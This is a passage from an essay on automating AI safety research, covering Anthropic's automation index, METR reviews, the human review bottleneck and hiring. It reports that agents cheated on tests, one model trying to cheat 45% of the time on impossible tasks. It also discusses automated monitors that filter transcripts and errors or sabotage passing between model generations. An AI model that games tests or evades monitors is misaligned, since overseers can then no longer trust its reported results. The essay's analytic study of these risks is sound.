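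Anthropic has also tried to measure automation in its own work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index with six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. No area that Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy.

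Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. If those models overrate AI's contribution, the 26% is too high. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. The index also covers all of the company's AI research and development, so it doesn't show how much safety research Claude leads.

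Agents speed up capabilities work too. In one week of July, about 12% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI-driven research and development went to safety. Anthropic calls that figure conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing. Still, if agents make every kind of research faster, safety will not catch up unless it gets a larger share of the agents.

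METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied the question from inside the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check either organisation's reasoning. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes this as a general problem, because almost all the evidence on automated AI research comes from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

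### Why checking becomes the limit

Anthropic's staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Waiting for training runs limits a larger staff in the same way, and computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law. If people must still do a share h of the work, and agents do the rest s times as fast, then

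overall speed-up = 1 / [h + (1 − h)/s]

If people must do 20% of the work, the whole job can never go more than five times as fast, however many agents do the rest.

| Share that people must still do | Speed-up if agents are 10 times as fast | Speed-up if agents are infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

For 100 people to do the work of 10,000, AI systems would have to do 99% of it. That seems a long way off for research that needs careful judgment.

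If an expert needed two days to check a paper that an agent wrote in six, one expert could keep up with three agents. All 600 technical safety researchers could keep up with 1,800 if they did nothing else. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, though most were presumably doing simpler tasks than writing research papers.

AI reviewers could reduce the work left for people. Anthropic already relies on automated monitors to watch its agents. According to Mint, one system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The safety of this arrangement depends on how well the software chooses those 50.

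It's less clear whether AI can judge research. In the Kirgis experiment, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. This was correct because both papers were bad, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. If AI reviewers learned to recognise good research reliably, the human share of the work could fall quickly.

### How errors could pass to the next model

Bowkis and colleagues examine a common plan for automating alignment, in which AI agents help researchers align and test the next model. If the evidence suggests that the new model is safe, its developer uses it to help align and test the model after that. A serious mistake at any stage could therefore put an unsafe model in charge of later safety research.

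This could happen even if no AI system tries to sabotage the work. When developers train agents to win human approval, the training removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. Suppose a developer runs five safety tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if the tests are independent, but could be as high as 1 in 10 if they all share the same flaw. Tests designed by copies of one model are more likely to share a flaw than tests designed by five separate research groups.

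The risk also builds up over time. If each new model had a 5% chance of passing its safety assessment because of a serious hidden error, the chance of at least one such error in ten models would be about 40%. Both calculations use invented numbers, and a later model might find an earlier mistake.

The evidence on cheating is mixed. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of their agents' 1,601 attempts, usually when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Opus 4.8 did the checking as well as the research, so it may have missed some cases. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. But Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The hardest alignment problems may similarly encourage cheating.

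Human researchers make mistakes too. For decades, physicists believed that an invisible substance carried light, until experiments corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because a developer could release a dangerous model before anyone noticed the error. This matters most for models that could do irreversible harm. Researchers can still learn from mistakes with weaker models, which is a good reason to test automated research now.

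### Who should the field hire?

People who expect agents to do most safety research soon would hire fewer juniors. Much junior work consists of programming a method, running it and comparing the results, and agents did all of this in both experiments. On this view, funders should spend more on computing power and on people who can build good benchmarks. Independent organisations would then risk depending on frontier developers for their workforce. Anthropic's restriction on its strongest model shows that a developer can withhold this labour from outsiders.

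If agents remain good at experiments but poor at judgment, the field needs more senior researchers to choose questions and assess results. Employers told MATS Research that senior researchers were already scarce, and every additional agent gives those researchers more to check. But future senior researchers will come mainly from today's juniors, so a field that stopped hiring juniors would make the shortage worse in a few years.

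Fellowships could respond by teaching judgment earlier. A fellow could review an agent's paper, then compare that review with one by an expert who had worked on the same question. This would take some of the expert's time, but one expert review could serve many fellows. The comparisons would also show employers which applicants can recognise weak research.

If automation is close, that is also a reason to hire quickly, because people have to build the benchmarks and check the first safety assessments before agents take over more of the work. This favours recruits from nearby fields, who need the least training. Recruits who mainly run experiments should know that their jobs may change soon.

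Automation could also reduce the number of people needed for a fixed amount of research. The earlier task list included 900 FTEs for open research challenges. If people had to do half of that work themselves and agents made the rest ten times as fast, 495 people would be enough. But capabilities researchers have the same agents, so safety teams may need all 900 people and the agents just to keep up.

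The current evidence best fits the second view, that agents can run experiments but people still have to judge research. That could change quickly. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models and more papers. If the original authors start accepting the agents' work, funders should move money from jobs that mainly involve running experiments to computing power and independent checking.
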